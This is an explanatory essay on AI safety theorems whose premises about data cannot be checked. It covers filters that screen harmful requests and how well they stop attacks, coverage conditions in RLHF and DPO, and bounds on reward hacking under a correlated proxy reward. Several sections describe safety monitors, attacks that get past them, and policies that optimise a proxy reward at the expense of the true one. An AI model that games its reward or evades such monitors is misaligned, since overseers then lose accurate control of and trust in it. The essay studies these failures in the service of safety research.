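# AI safety guarantees that rest on unmeasurable properties of data

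## What a conditional guarantee is, and why some premises cannot be checked

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and interpretability is the study of what goes on inside them. Researchers in both fields have proved theorems stating that a method is safe or that an explanation of a model is faithful. Many of these theorems are conditional guarantees, which means they limit how likely or how large a failure can be if the data have some property A. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from this premise, but not that real data have property A. For text, images and the internal states of a neural network, often no one knows how to check whether they do.

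Other fields rely on conditional guarantees too. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of cryptography, where most guarantees assume an attacker with limited computing time. In AI the assumption usually concerns data, because AI systems learn from data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that most alignment techniques work by shaping the training data, and that two networks can do equally well on those data while computing their answers in different ways. Such networks may behave differently on new inputs. A theorem about behaviour on new inputs therefore needs some assumption about how those inputs relate to the training data.

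### The general form

A distribution assigns a probability to every possible outcome, for instance to every request that users might send to a chatbot. A sample is a finite number of draws from a distribution. In the form that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a guarantee reads:

If the distribution has property A, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most ε.

δ is the upper limit on the chance of an unlucky sample, and ε is the upper limit on the failure rate when the sample is decent. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, a developer who collected new data and trained a system on it 100 times would expect at least 95 of the systems to fail on no more than 1 percent of inputs.

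Take a filter that blocks harmful requests to a language model. As the model reads a request, its layers turn the text into long lists of numbers, the activations. A simple filter weights the activations, adds them up and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w·x + b), and the filter blocks the request if score > τ

Here x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, σ an S-shaped squeezing function and τ the threshold. Real systems use filters of this kind, known as linear probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

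*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) proves a guarantee for filters that monitor whole conversations. The developer collects n example attacks, marks the turn at which each one succeeds, and picks the most lenient threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the target share of attacks to stop. With 99 examples and γ = 0.9, the threshold has to stop 90. The filter then stops the next attack in time with probability at least γ, provided that the examples and the next attack are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. (This probability averages over the sample as well as the new attack, so γ replaces both ε and δ.) The guarantee holds even if the filter's score is poor, although a poor score will make the filter cut off many innocent conversations. Across 78 combinations of dataset, setting and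 classifier, the paper reports no violation when the test attacks came from the same source as the examples. In deployment, whether the attacks are exchangeable depends on what future attackers do.

In other guarantees the premise is easier to miss. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) fitted a mixture of bell curves to the activations of 10,000 toxic texts and calculated the probability that an activation drawn from the mixture scores above the filter's threshold. The certified probability was 90 percent for a filter built on GPT-2 and 55 percent for one built on BERT. The calculation is exact for the mixture, but it applies to real toxic text only to the extent that the activations of such text follow those bell curves.

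### Coverage

Suppose that developers train the filter on requests from a distribution q, while users send requests from a distribution p. The density ratio of a request x is p(x)/q(x): how much likelier the request is in use than in training. Coverage is how much probability q gives to the outcomes that matter under p, and a common measure of it is the largest density ratio:

C = the maximum over x of p(x)/q(x)

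Suppose requests written in code make up 1 in 1,000 training requests but 1 in 50 requests in use, with the mix otherwise unchanged. Then C = 20. If the filter errs on 0.1 percent of requests under the training distribution, it errs on at most 20 × 0.1 = 2 percent in use. The error rate reaches 2 percent if all the errors fall on coded requests.

Theorists of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, apply the same measure to policies. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the response. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) distinguishes all-policy coverage, which requires C to stay bounded for everything that any policy might reach, from single-policy coverage, which requires this for one chosen policy. All-policy coverage is hard to satisfy. In the game of Go, for example,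 almost every position is reachable under some policy, so C grows with the number of positions even when the data are spread evenly over all of them.

Often a theorem uses an average of the density ratio instead of its maximum. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio, and the chi-squared divergence is the variance of the ratio:

KL(p‖q) = average under p of log(p/q)

χ²(p‖q) = variance under q of p/q = (average under p of p/q) − 1

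They react very differently to rare events. With coded requests at 1 in 50 in use, the values are as follows.

| Coded requests in training | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.18 | 400 |

Making coded requests a thousand times rarer in training roughly quadruples the KL divergence but multiplies the chi-squared divergence by more than a thousand. The KL divergence can therefore be small even when the filter was trained on almost no coded requests. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that accounts for the tail, the coverage profile, which is the probability under p that the density ratio is at least N. For N = 100, this probability is zero in the upper row of the table and 2 percent in the lower row.

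### Margin

Margin, or separation, is the distance between examples of different classes, or between examples and a decision boundary. Harmful and harmless requests are r-separated if every harmful request is at least 2r away from every harmless one. If the closest such pair has activations (3, 4) and (0, 0), the distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so r can be at most 2.5. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that for any r-separated data, there is a classifier that labels every example correctly and keeps the right label when an example shifts by less than r. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find this classifier.

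Harmful and harmless requests that look well separated in one collection may overlap in another. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, trained linear probes for five models on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests. The chance that a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one was at least 0.996 on broad test data. It fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on 70 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. With its threshold unchanged, the probe for one Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

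Within a pair, the harmful request still usually scored higher, but that doesn't ensure that a single threshold can separate harmful from harmless requests across pairs. If one pair scores 5 and 4 and another scores 3 and 2, the harmful request leads by 1 in both, yet no threshold works because the harmless 4 outscores the harmful 3. Retraining on matched pairs recovered the distinction in the three models where Schwarz tried it. The activations held the needed information, but the broad training data had never required the probe to use it.

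### Correlation

A reward is a number that scores an action. The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the score that training actually optimises. For the filter, the true reward might be 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each mistake, with the verdicts of an automated grader as the proxy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, measure the quality of a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, the model before optimisation:

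r = average under the base policy of [(proxy − mean proxy) / sd proxy] × [(true − mean true) / sd true]

where sd is the standard deviation. If the base filter is right in half of its decisions, the grader approves half of them, and the two verdicts agree in 90 cases out of 100, then r = 0.8.

Because r is measured under the base policy, it can stay high even when the grader has a flaw that optimisation will amplify. Suppose the grader wrongly approves of blocking any request that mentions a medicine. The base filter almost never blocks such requests, so the flaw barely lowers r, but a filter optimised on the grader's verdicts will learn to block them all. The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues proved therefore depends both on r and on how far the optimised policy strays from the base policy, measured by the chi-squared divergence. The penalty in this divergence grows exponentially with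 the logarithm of the density ratio, while the penalty in the KL divergence grows linearly.

### Three obstacles to checking

All of these quantities have short formulas. Putting real numbers into the formulas is another matter.

Sometimes the formula contains a quantity that nobody observes. A developer can count coded requests once someone has thought of the category, but a density ratio for whole texts requires the probability that the world produces a given paragraph, and counting can't supply it because most paragraphs occur once or never. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither the KL divergence nor the coverage profile can in general be estimated, since both depend on the unknown density of the data. They note an exception for data written by another model, whose own probabilities give the density. Correlation has the same problem, because computing it requires the true reward. Laidlaw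 and colleagues could not access the true reward for language models, so they used a larger reward model instead.

Other premises depend on events too rare to show up in a sample. After 1,000 test requests without a failure, a developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a billion requests would produce three million failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write that typical evaluation sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. The failures that worry developers most are rarer still. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries from testers trying to break an older filter, and 2 in 226,000 for a newer design.

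An event missing from the data can also make a divergence infinite. Chen and colleagues give the example of a coin that very rarely lands heads. A short run of flips may contain no heads, and the model that best fits such a run gives heads a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the coin to the model is then infinite, but this can't be detected from the recorded flips.

Jones and colleagues offer a partial workaround. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even if it has not yet produced one, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. The method is useful, but it rests on the further premises that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones and that the tail of the risk distribution keeps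 its shape beyond the measured range.

Other premises involve no hidden quantities or rare events but still take too many steps to check. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A standard premise for recovering the right directions is the restricted isometry property (RIP), the condition that every small set of dictionary directions is nearly orthogonal. The dictionary is stored in a file and can be inspected directly. But as *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) points out, a brute-force check has to go through every set of directions up to the chosen size. A dictionary of 10,000 directions contains about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten.

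A better algorithm probably won't make the check practical. *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (Bandeira and Dobriban, 2012) showed that no efficient test for RIP exists unless P = NP, that is, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to verify is also quick to solve. *Approximately certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2017) extends the result to approximate tests. Both results concern the worst case, and the 2017 paper leaves open how hard the task is for a typical dictionary.

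Margins are similarly hard to check. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing how often a network stays correct under every shift of a given size is NP-hard in general. The usual remedy is to restrict the network so that its output cannot change faster than its input, which makes a cautious lower bound quick to compute.

### False premises and unchecked ones

The premise that the data have property A is false if they lack it, and unchecked if nobody has established whether they have it. An unchecked premise may well be true.

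Some premises can be tested and turn out to be false, such as the premise that a threshold calibrated on one set of prompts will suit another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), the threshold for probes that detect harmful requests did not carry over, and on an independent set of prompts the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign ones that sounded harmful. Other premises can be shown to be false without any measurement. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) considers guarantees based on exchangeability when some class of examples is missing from the calibration data. A new example of that class is not exchangeable with the rest, so the bound does not apply to it.

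If a premise is false, the guarantee no longer holds, but the method may still work. Zhang and colleagues deliberately broke their own premise by setting the filter's threshold with some attack strategies and testing it with others. The filter still stopped the promised share of attacks in most cases, but not all. They could identify the cases where it fell short because they had chosen the new strategies themselves and could count the attacks that got through. A developer can't do the same for strategies that nobody has thought of yet.

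## Proofs that assume the training data cover the right answers

A developer who trains a chatbot on a fixed set of human judgements also has to worry about unseen cases. People judged responses that an earlier model wrote, and training pushes the new model towards responses that nobody has judged.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Most theorems about RLHF assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response a has a true reward r(a) and

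probability that a person prefers a to b = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ is the S-shaped function from the filter's score. If r(a) exceeds r(b) by 1, people pick a about 73 percent of the time. The developer fits a reward model to the comparisons and then adjusts the base policy to score well on it, with a penalty for KL divergence from the base policy. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the reward model and fits the policy to the comparisons directly.

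### How errors travel from the data to the new policy

Fitting keeps the reward model accurate on the kind of responses in the data. Let μ be the policy that wrote those responses, π the new policy, and C the largest density ratio π/μ. Then

average squared error under π = average under μ of (π/μ) × squared error ≤ C × average squared error under μ

Suppose the average squared error is 0.01 on the data and C = 50. Under the new policy it can reach 0.5, so a typical error can grow from 0.1 to about 0.7. An error of that size can reverse the order of two responses whose true rewards differ by 0.5. Optimisation makes such errors more likely, because it moves probability towards responses that the reward model overrates. If π produces responses that μ never produces, C is infinite and the inequality sets no limit on the error.

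### Three coverage conditions

The strictest condition is all-policy coverage. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) writes it for the case where the base policy supplied the responses:

C_all = the maximum of π(a|x)/μ(a|x) over all candidate policies π, prompts x and responses a

For single-policy coverage, the only policy that counts is the best one, π*:

C_single = the maximum of π*(a|x)/μ(a|x) over all prompts x and responses a

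Suppose the base policy gives the ideal answer to some prompt once in 1,000 attempts and a persuasive but dangerous answer once in 10 million. If π* always gives the ideal answer, this prompt requires C_single to be 1,000. If any candidate policy always gives the dangerous answer, C_all has to be at least 10 million.

The weaker condition is enough if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning that it subtracts a margin of uncertainty from each estimated reward. Suppose it estimates a reward of 0.7 ± 0.01 for a response that appears often in the data and 0.9 ± 0.5 for one that hardly appears. It compares 0.69 with 0.4 and chooses the familiar response. Underrating unfamiliar responses does no harm as long as the responses of π* are familiar. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves guarantees for an algorithm that needs less computation because it does not subtract this margin,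 but the guarantees still depend on how well the pairs of responses in the data cover the pairs that matter.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that, for problems with a limited number of situations, single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for learning from fixed data. If the coefficient is finite, the number of samples needed is proportional to it. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. The number of samples needed also grows with the number of situations, which makes it impractically large for text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. Theorems for language models therefore add assumptions about how rewards generalise from one response to another.

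Theorists still rely on coverage assumptions. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (October 2026) assumes single-policy coverage for its guarantee.

The weaker premise is easier for data to satisfy but harder to check. If π and μ are both language models, a developer can compute π(a|x)/μ(a|x) for any given response, since each model assigns the response a probability. But C_single involves π*, the policy that the developer has yet to find.

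*Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a third condition, the generalised coverage coefficient, which compares errors instead of probabilities. It is the smallest number C_gen such that, for every candidate policy,

average under π* of (candidate's reward error)² ≤ C_gen × average under μ of (candidate's reward error)²

Each candidate policy implies a reward for every response. The policy's error is the difference between that reward and the true one, after shifting both rewards to average zero under μ.

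Suppose the candidates differ only in the weight they give to politeness. Politeness has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1 under μ, and a mean square of 4 under π*. Then C_gen = 4, even if μ never produces a response that π* would, which makes the largest density ratio infinite. The data need to cover only the properties on which rewards depend. But the developer has to assume that reward stays linear in politeness at levels that the data don't contain.

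With n comparisons, *Beyond RLHF* proves that the KL divergence from the target policy to the learned one is at most a constant times

(C_gen/γ²) × ln(number of candidates/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, where γ describes how sharply people's preferences follow the target policy's probabilities. Doubling C_gen doubles the number of comparisons needed. The theorem also assumes that the target policy is among the candidates. Since C_gen is an average under that unknown policy, a developer can't calculate it from the data.

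DPO is especially vulnerable to poor coverage. Its loss depends only on the responses in the dataset, so it doesn't directly penalise the policy for moving probability to other responses. The KL penalty in RLHF does, because its calculation uses responses from the new policy. *Beyond RLHF* cites a 2024 result by Song and colleagues that, when the base policy's coverage is incomplete, DPO can produce responses the base policy would never give.

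### Coverage by the model itself

A similar question arises about the model from which this training starts. Methods applied after pretraining mostly amplify responses that the model can already produce. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses to a prompt and a scorer picks the best. Chen and colleagues prove that its success depends on the coverage profile:

Cov_N(π‖π̂) = probability, when π writes the response y, that π(y|x)/π̂(y|x) ≥ N

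Here π̂ is the model and π is a policy that does the task well. Despite the name, a large value means poor coverage.

To see why a small value is enough, suppose that at least half of π's responses to a prompt are correct and have a density ratio below M. Each response from the model is then correct with probability at least 1/(2M), and the chance that 2M × ln(1/ε) responses are all wrong is at most ε. For M = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 921 responses. By the general theorem, 2M × ln(1/ε) samples bring the average reward to within Cov_M + ε of π's if Cov_M is at most one half.

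For the converse, suppose the correct responses are exactly those whose density ratio is at least 2N. The model gives them at most 1/(2N) of the probability that π does. N attempts by the model therefore produce a correct response at most half as often as a single attempt by π, so the success rate of best-of-N sampling falls short of π's by at least half of Cov_2N.

The converse assumes the least favourable reward, so on a task with many acceptable answers, best-of-N sampling can succeed even if the coverage profile looks bad. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may be too conservative, and note that in a reasoning task it may be enough to cover the final answer and not the exact wording of the steps.

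### From KL divergence to coverage

Developers usually judge a pretrained model by its log loss, the average of −log π̂(y|x) over real text. The log loss equals the KL divergence from the data to the model plus a constant, so it would be convenient if a small KL divergence ensured good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that for N > e

Cov_N ≤ KL/(log N − 1)

The proof uses the density ratio R = π/π̂. The quantity log R − 1 + 1/R is never negative. Its average under π is at most the KL divergence, because the average of 1/R is at most 1. With probability Cov_N, R is at least N, and the quantity is then at least log N − 1. So Cov_N × (log N − 1) is at most the KL divergence.

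If the KL divergence is 2 and the developer accepts a shortfall of 0.1, then log N − 1 has to be 20, so N is e²¹, or about 1.3 billion samples for each prompt. (The earlier theorem adds a factor of 2 ln(1/ε).) Halving the acceptable shortfall to 0.05 raises N to e⁴¹, about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Apart from small terms, the KL divergence alone cannot give a better bound of this kind. If π gives a certain response 10 percent of the time and the model gives it 1.3 billion times less often, the KL divergence is almost exactly 2, and best-of-N sampling will practically never find the response. The divergence is also 2 if every response of π is e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely under the model, but then Cov_8 is zero and a few dozen samples suffice. The first case needs more than ten million times as many samples as the second.

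Long responses make the bound even weaker, because the KL divergence of a whole response adds up over its tokens. At 0.002 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 2 and one of 2,000 tokens has a divergence of 4. With a shortfall of 0.1, the longer response requires e⁴¹ samples instead of e²¹.

The coin that made the KL divergence infinite shows that coverage can be good even when the bound is useless. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.001 and 100 training flips contain no heads, which happens with probability 0.90. Cov_N is then 0.001 for every N of 2 or more, because the model's only serious mistake is ruling out heads. More generally, if n flips contain no heads, the probability of heads is at most ln(1/δ)/n with confidence 1 − δ, and the same limit applies to the coverage shortfall.

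How much a shortfall of 0.001 matters depends on what heads stand for. The model loses nothing of value if they are an unusual turn of phrase, but if they are the right response to a rare emergency, the model will never give it, however many samples the developer draws. The coverage profile is the same in both cases.

### Why ordinary training improves coverage

Chen and colleagues go on to prove that the coin example is typical. Pretraining selects the model that gives the training text the highest probability. A model that gives a training example 1/N of its true probability scores log N lower on that example than the true distribution does. A model that does this on many examples would score poorly overall and would not be selected. For models with d parameters, the theorem bounds Cov_N by roughly d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. Unlike the KL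 divergence, this bound hardly grows with the length of the responses. In a graph-reasoning experiment, coverage worsened late in training while the KL divergence kept improving.

The theorem has two premises about the data. One of the candidate models has to match the data distribution exactly, although the paper relaxes this for some classes of model. The other premise is that the training text itself contains good responses often enough. Suppose that a fraction s of the responses in the text are correct on every prompt. Then the shortfall on the task is at most

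Cov_sN(data‖model)/s

If a model's shortfall against the text is 1 percent and the text is right 10 percent of the time, the model's shortfall on the task is at most 10 percent. If the text is right only 1 percent of the time, the bound is 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. The breakdown value of s, how often the text is right, is therefore 1 percent for this model. For most tasks, a developer doesn't know s, and it is hardest to estimate for tasks that people do badly or rarely write about.

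### What a developer can estimate

Even the shortfall against the text can't in general be estimated, because Chen and colleagues' remark that the coverage profile can't be estimated in general applies here too. The log loss is easy to estimate and is an upper bound on the KL divergence, but it includes the natural unpredictability of text. With a log loss of 100 for a whole response, the bound on coverage would require e¹⁰⁰¹ samples to reach a shortfall of 0.1.

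The exception is distillation, where a model learns from a teacher model's responses. The developer can draw responses from the teacher, compute the density ratio for each and count how many exceed N. If none of 3,000 responses exceeds N, Cov_N is below about 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence. This checks coverage of the teacher's responses on prompts like those in the sample, which is of little help if those responses are wrong.

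For other data, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament between candidate models, such as checkpoints saved during training. For each pair of candidates A and B, the developer measures the share of held-out responses to which B gives at least N times the probability A does. A's score is the largest such share across all its rivals, and the candidate with the lowest score wins. Suppose there are two candidates and 1,000 held-out responses. If B gives at least N times A's probability to 30 responses, and A gives at least N times B's probability to 5, then A scores 3 percent and B scores 0.5 percent, so the developer picks B. The calculation uses only the probabilities the candidates assign to real text.

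The guarantee holds the winner to a more lenient threshold than the best candidate. With N = 10,000, for example, the winner's Cov at a threshold of one million is at most a constant times the sum of 0.01, the best candidate's Cov at a threshold of 100, and a term that shrinks as the held-out sample grows. The proof does not require any candidate to match the data exactly.

A developer can use a tournament to choose a checkpoint, but can't use it to establish that the checkpoint covers the right response. If every checkpoint gives the right response the same negligible probability, the ratios between them are all close to 1 and every score is low.

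### Collecting fresh data

Another remedy is to stop relying on fixed data. In on-policy training, the current model writes new responses, people or an AI annotator compare them, and the developer updates the model and repeats the process. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, prove that coverage improves during this process.

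They assume that rewards are a weighted sum of known features of a response, and they measure coverage by how much the features vary under each policy. A policy whose weights are at distance r from the target's has a coverage coefficient of at most e²ʳ. This limit is about 400 at a distance of 3 and about 7 at a distance of 1. If the first batch of comparisons is large enough to bring the policy from 3 to 1, the second batch will come from a policy with much better coverage and will be far more informative, and the third will be better still.

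To bring the error down to ε, on-policy DPO needs on the order of C × ln(1/ε) comparisons, where C is the coverage coefficient at the start. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the base policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε². With C = 400 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, that is about 1,800 comparisons against 4 million. On-policy DPO also outperformed DPO on fixed data in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

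The theorem applies only if each batch is larger than a threshold that depends on C, and C depends on the unknown target policy. A developer can choose large batches to be safe but has no direct way to confirm that they are large enough. The annotator's choices must also follow the true reward exactly, apart from Bradley-Terry randomness. If an AI annotator has a consistent bias, new batches will repeat the bias instead of correcting it. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on the same AI annotator can lead to overfitting or degenerate behaviour.

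Fresh data also can't include responses that the current model never generates. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, in the worst case, any learner that starts from the base policy needs roughly as many samples as the coverage coefficient, whether or not it collects new data. With fewer samples, the best response may not have appeared at all. Kim and colleagues avoid this dependence on coverage with a different sampler, which chooses responses with varied features and needs only two rounds. This works because the features are known in advance.

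Experiments with rewards for correct answers are consistent with this. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares an unmodified base model with one that first learned the correct derivation of an answer. After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned the derivation gave an exact match about 85 percent of the time, while the base model stalled near 10 percent. The base model rarely produced the full chain of reasoning, so it almost never received a reward to learn from.

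### Coverage proxies

When fresh data are too expensive or risky to collect, a developer can compute an approximate measure of coverage and hold back any policy that scores badly. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) recommends estimating density ratios or ridge leverage scores before trying to improve a policy on fixed data. If coverage is poor, it advises developers to use the data only to estimate a range for the policy's performance, and not to deploy the policy until they have more data.

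A ridge leverage score measures how unusual an input is, given the features of the training data:

score(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (λI + sum over the training data of φφᵀ)⁻¹ φ(x)

where φ is the list of features, I the identity matrix and λ a small positive constant. In the simplest case each example has exactly one feature, and the score is 1/(λ + the number of training examples with that feature). With λ = 1, a feature with 999 examples scores 0.001 and a feature with none scores 1.

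The score is easy to compute and needs no unknown probabilities, but it reflects only differences that the features express. If no feature distinguishes requests written in code from ordinary ones, coded requests will look well covered even if the data contain none. A low score therefore supports a guarantee only if the features capture everything the reward depends on. Steier warns that applying theorems for linear rewards to arbitrary features of a deep network can create misleading confidence, and suggests testing the fit on held-out data. Such a test can reveal a poor fit only on the kind of data already collected.

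A developer can estimate density ratios by sampling responses from a new policy and comparing their probabilities under the new and base policies, which catches widespread drift. But a sample of 1,000 responses will probably miss a response that the new policy gives once in 100,000 times, even if its ratio is very large. If people or several older models wrote the original data, the developer may not have the probability needed for the denominator.

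### When the class of possible rewards is too rich

If coverage is known to be excellent, the N responses in best-of-N sampling will almost certainly include a good one, but something still has to recognise it. Chen and colleagues assume that the scorer uses the true reward. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) remove this assumption in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* and ask when a learner can find a good response if it has to learn from examples what "good" means.

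Every response in their setting is either good or bad, and the base policy gives a good one with probability at least γ on every prompt. The learner sees m training prompts with k labelled responses each, then has to pick a good response from k candidates for a new prompt. About (1/γ) × ln(1/ε) candidates are enough to include a good one with probability 1 − ε. For γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, that is ten candidates.

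Whether the learner can pick the right one depends on the class of reward functions it treats as possible. Given d pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, there are 2ᵈ ways to label one response in each pair good and the other bad. If the class contains a reward function for each of these labelings, knowing the labels for some pairs reveals nothing about the rest. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set of pairs exists. Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible, for every level of coverage and accuracy, if and only if this dimension is finite.

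The proof of failure uses a base policy that picks a pair at random and then gives either response with equal probability. Half of its responses are good, so coverage is very high. With m training prompts and k responses each, the training data reveal the answer for at most mk pairs. If the dimension d is greater than 4mk², the candidates for a new prompt all come from unrevealed pairs with probability at least 3/4. The learner can then only guess, so its average error rate is at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. For 1,000 training prompts and ten responses each, a dimension just above 400,000 is enough. Picking a response blindly would give an error rate of 1/2, so the 10,000 labels may have reduced the error very little.

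If the dimension is finite, a tournament between responses works. The learner trains a comparator on pairs with one good and one bad response, uses it to compare every pair of candidates, and returns the response with the most wins. Suppose B of the candidates are bad and the comparator is right whenever it compares a good response with a bad one. A good response then beats all B bad ones, while a bad response can beat at most the other B − 1, so the response with the most wins is good. The number of training prompts needed grows as d × k²/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

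The more common approach of fitting a reward model and choosing the response with the highest score can fail even when the dimension is zero. In one example from the paper, every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. All reward functions in the class agree that A is good but disagree about B, so a learner can always choose A. But a reward model that fits the training data perfectly may still rate B as good on new prompts, and B may then be returned instead of A.

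These results assume that the true reward is in the class and that each prompt comes with several graded responses, whereas human feedback usually consists of comparisons between two responses. The distinction between finite and infinite dimension is also of little use in assessing a particular reward model, because any network stored in a computer has finite dimension. A network with one billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent at most 2 to the power of 16 billion reward functions, so its dimension is at most 16 billion. The true figure may be far lower, but if it were near that limit, the theorem would require more labelled prompts than anyone could collect, however good the coverage.

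## Proofs that assume the measured reward tracks the true one

Even with excellent coverage, a developer has to optimise a proxy reward, which is rarely exactly what the developer wants. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising the proxy reward and ending up with a policy whose true reward is lower than the base policy's. A theorem that rules out reward hacking has to assume something about how the two rewards are related.

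Strict assumptions about how closely the measured reward, or proxy, tracks the true one make proofs easier, but real rewards violate them. Laidlaw and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy is unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. Other work assumes that the two rewards differ by at most some constant everywhere, yet a grader that handles ordinary requests well can be very wrong about unusual ones. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the correlation r between the two rewards under the base policy is above zero, and they call such a proxy r-correlated.

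### From correlation to a guarantee

Let P and T be the proxy and true rewards, standardized as in the formula for r. Under the base policy, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and the average of P × T is r. Under the new policy, the mean of P is the proxy gain and the mean of T is the true gain.

The proof looks at the difference D = P − rT. Under the base policy D has mean 0, and its variance is

1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r²

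Under the new policy, the mean of D is the proxy gain minus r times the true gain. With L as the density ratio of the new policy to the base policy, this mean is also an average over the base policy's behaviour:

proxy gain − r × true gain = average under the base policy of (L − 1) × D

Subtracting 1 from L changes nothing, because D averages zero under the base policy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the two average squares. The average square of L − 1 is the chi-squared divergence χ², and the average square of D is 1 − r². So the left-hand side is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem:

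true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Suppose optimisation raises the proxy reward by one standard deviation and the divergence is 2. The true reward then rises by at least 0.43 standard deviations if r = 0.9, and by at least 0.19 if r = 0.8. At r = 0.71 the guaranteed gain is zero. This is the breakdown value, and below it the theorem no longer rules out reward hacking. In general,

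breakdown value of r = √(1 − (proxy gain)²/χ²)

Further optimisation can raise the breakdown value. If the proxy gain doubles to 2 while the divergence grows to 40, r must exceed 0.95.

Despite the factor 1/r, the largest gain that can be guaranteed shrinks as the proxy gets worse, because the proxy gain can't exceed √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues use this limit to show that the guaranteed gain is at most √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is half of √χ² for r = 0.8 and about a twentieth of it for r = 0.1.

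The theorem also suggests an objective to maximise, the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The base policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so a developer who knows r and maximises the bound can't end up with a negative guaranteed gain. But Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards and yet no policy has a positive bound. For every such r, there are also tasks where maximising the bound finds the policy with the highest true reward.

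The divergence makes the guarantee hard to obtain for long texts. If the new policy's χ² divergence from the base policy is 0.01 at every token, regardless of the preceding text, then 1 + χ² for the whole text is multiplied by 1.01 at each token. After 1,000 tokens, χ² is about 21,000. Even with r = 0.99, the proxy reward would then have to rise by more than 20 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any gain in true reward.

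### What the base policy never does

The theorem's second premise, which is easier to overlook, is that the new policy takes only actions that the base policy has some chance of taking. Correlation under the base policy places no limit on the true reward of an action that the base policy never takes, so a single such action could be arbitrarily bad. If the new policy has any chance of taking one, its divergence from the base policy is infinite.

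A language model normally gives every token some positive probability, so a chatbot formally satisfies this premise. But a response that the base policy almost never gives can weaken the guarantee nearly as much as one it never gives. If the base policy gives a response once in a million times and the new policy gives it 1 percent of the time, that response alone adds 100 to the divergence. With r = 0.9, the proxy gain would then have to exceed 4.4 standard deviations for the theorem to certify an improvement. The premise also rules out some good policies, because the theorem can't certify an improvement that requires doing something the base policy never does.

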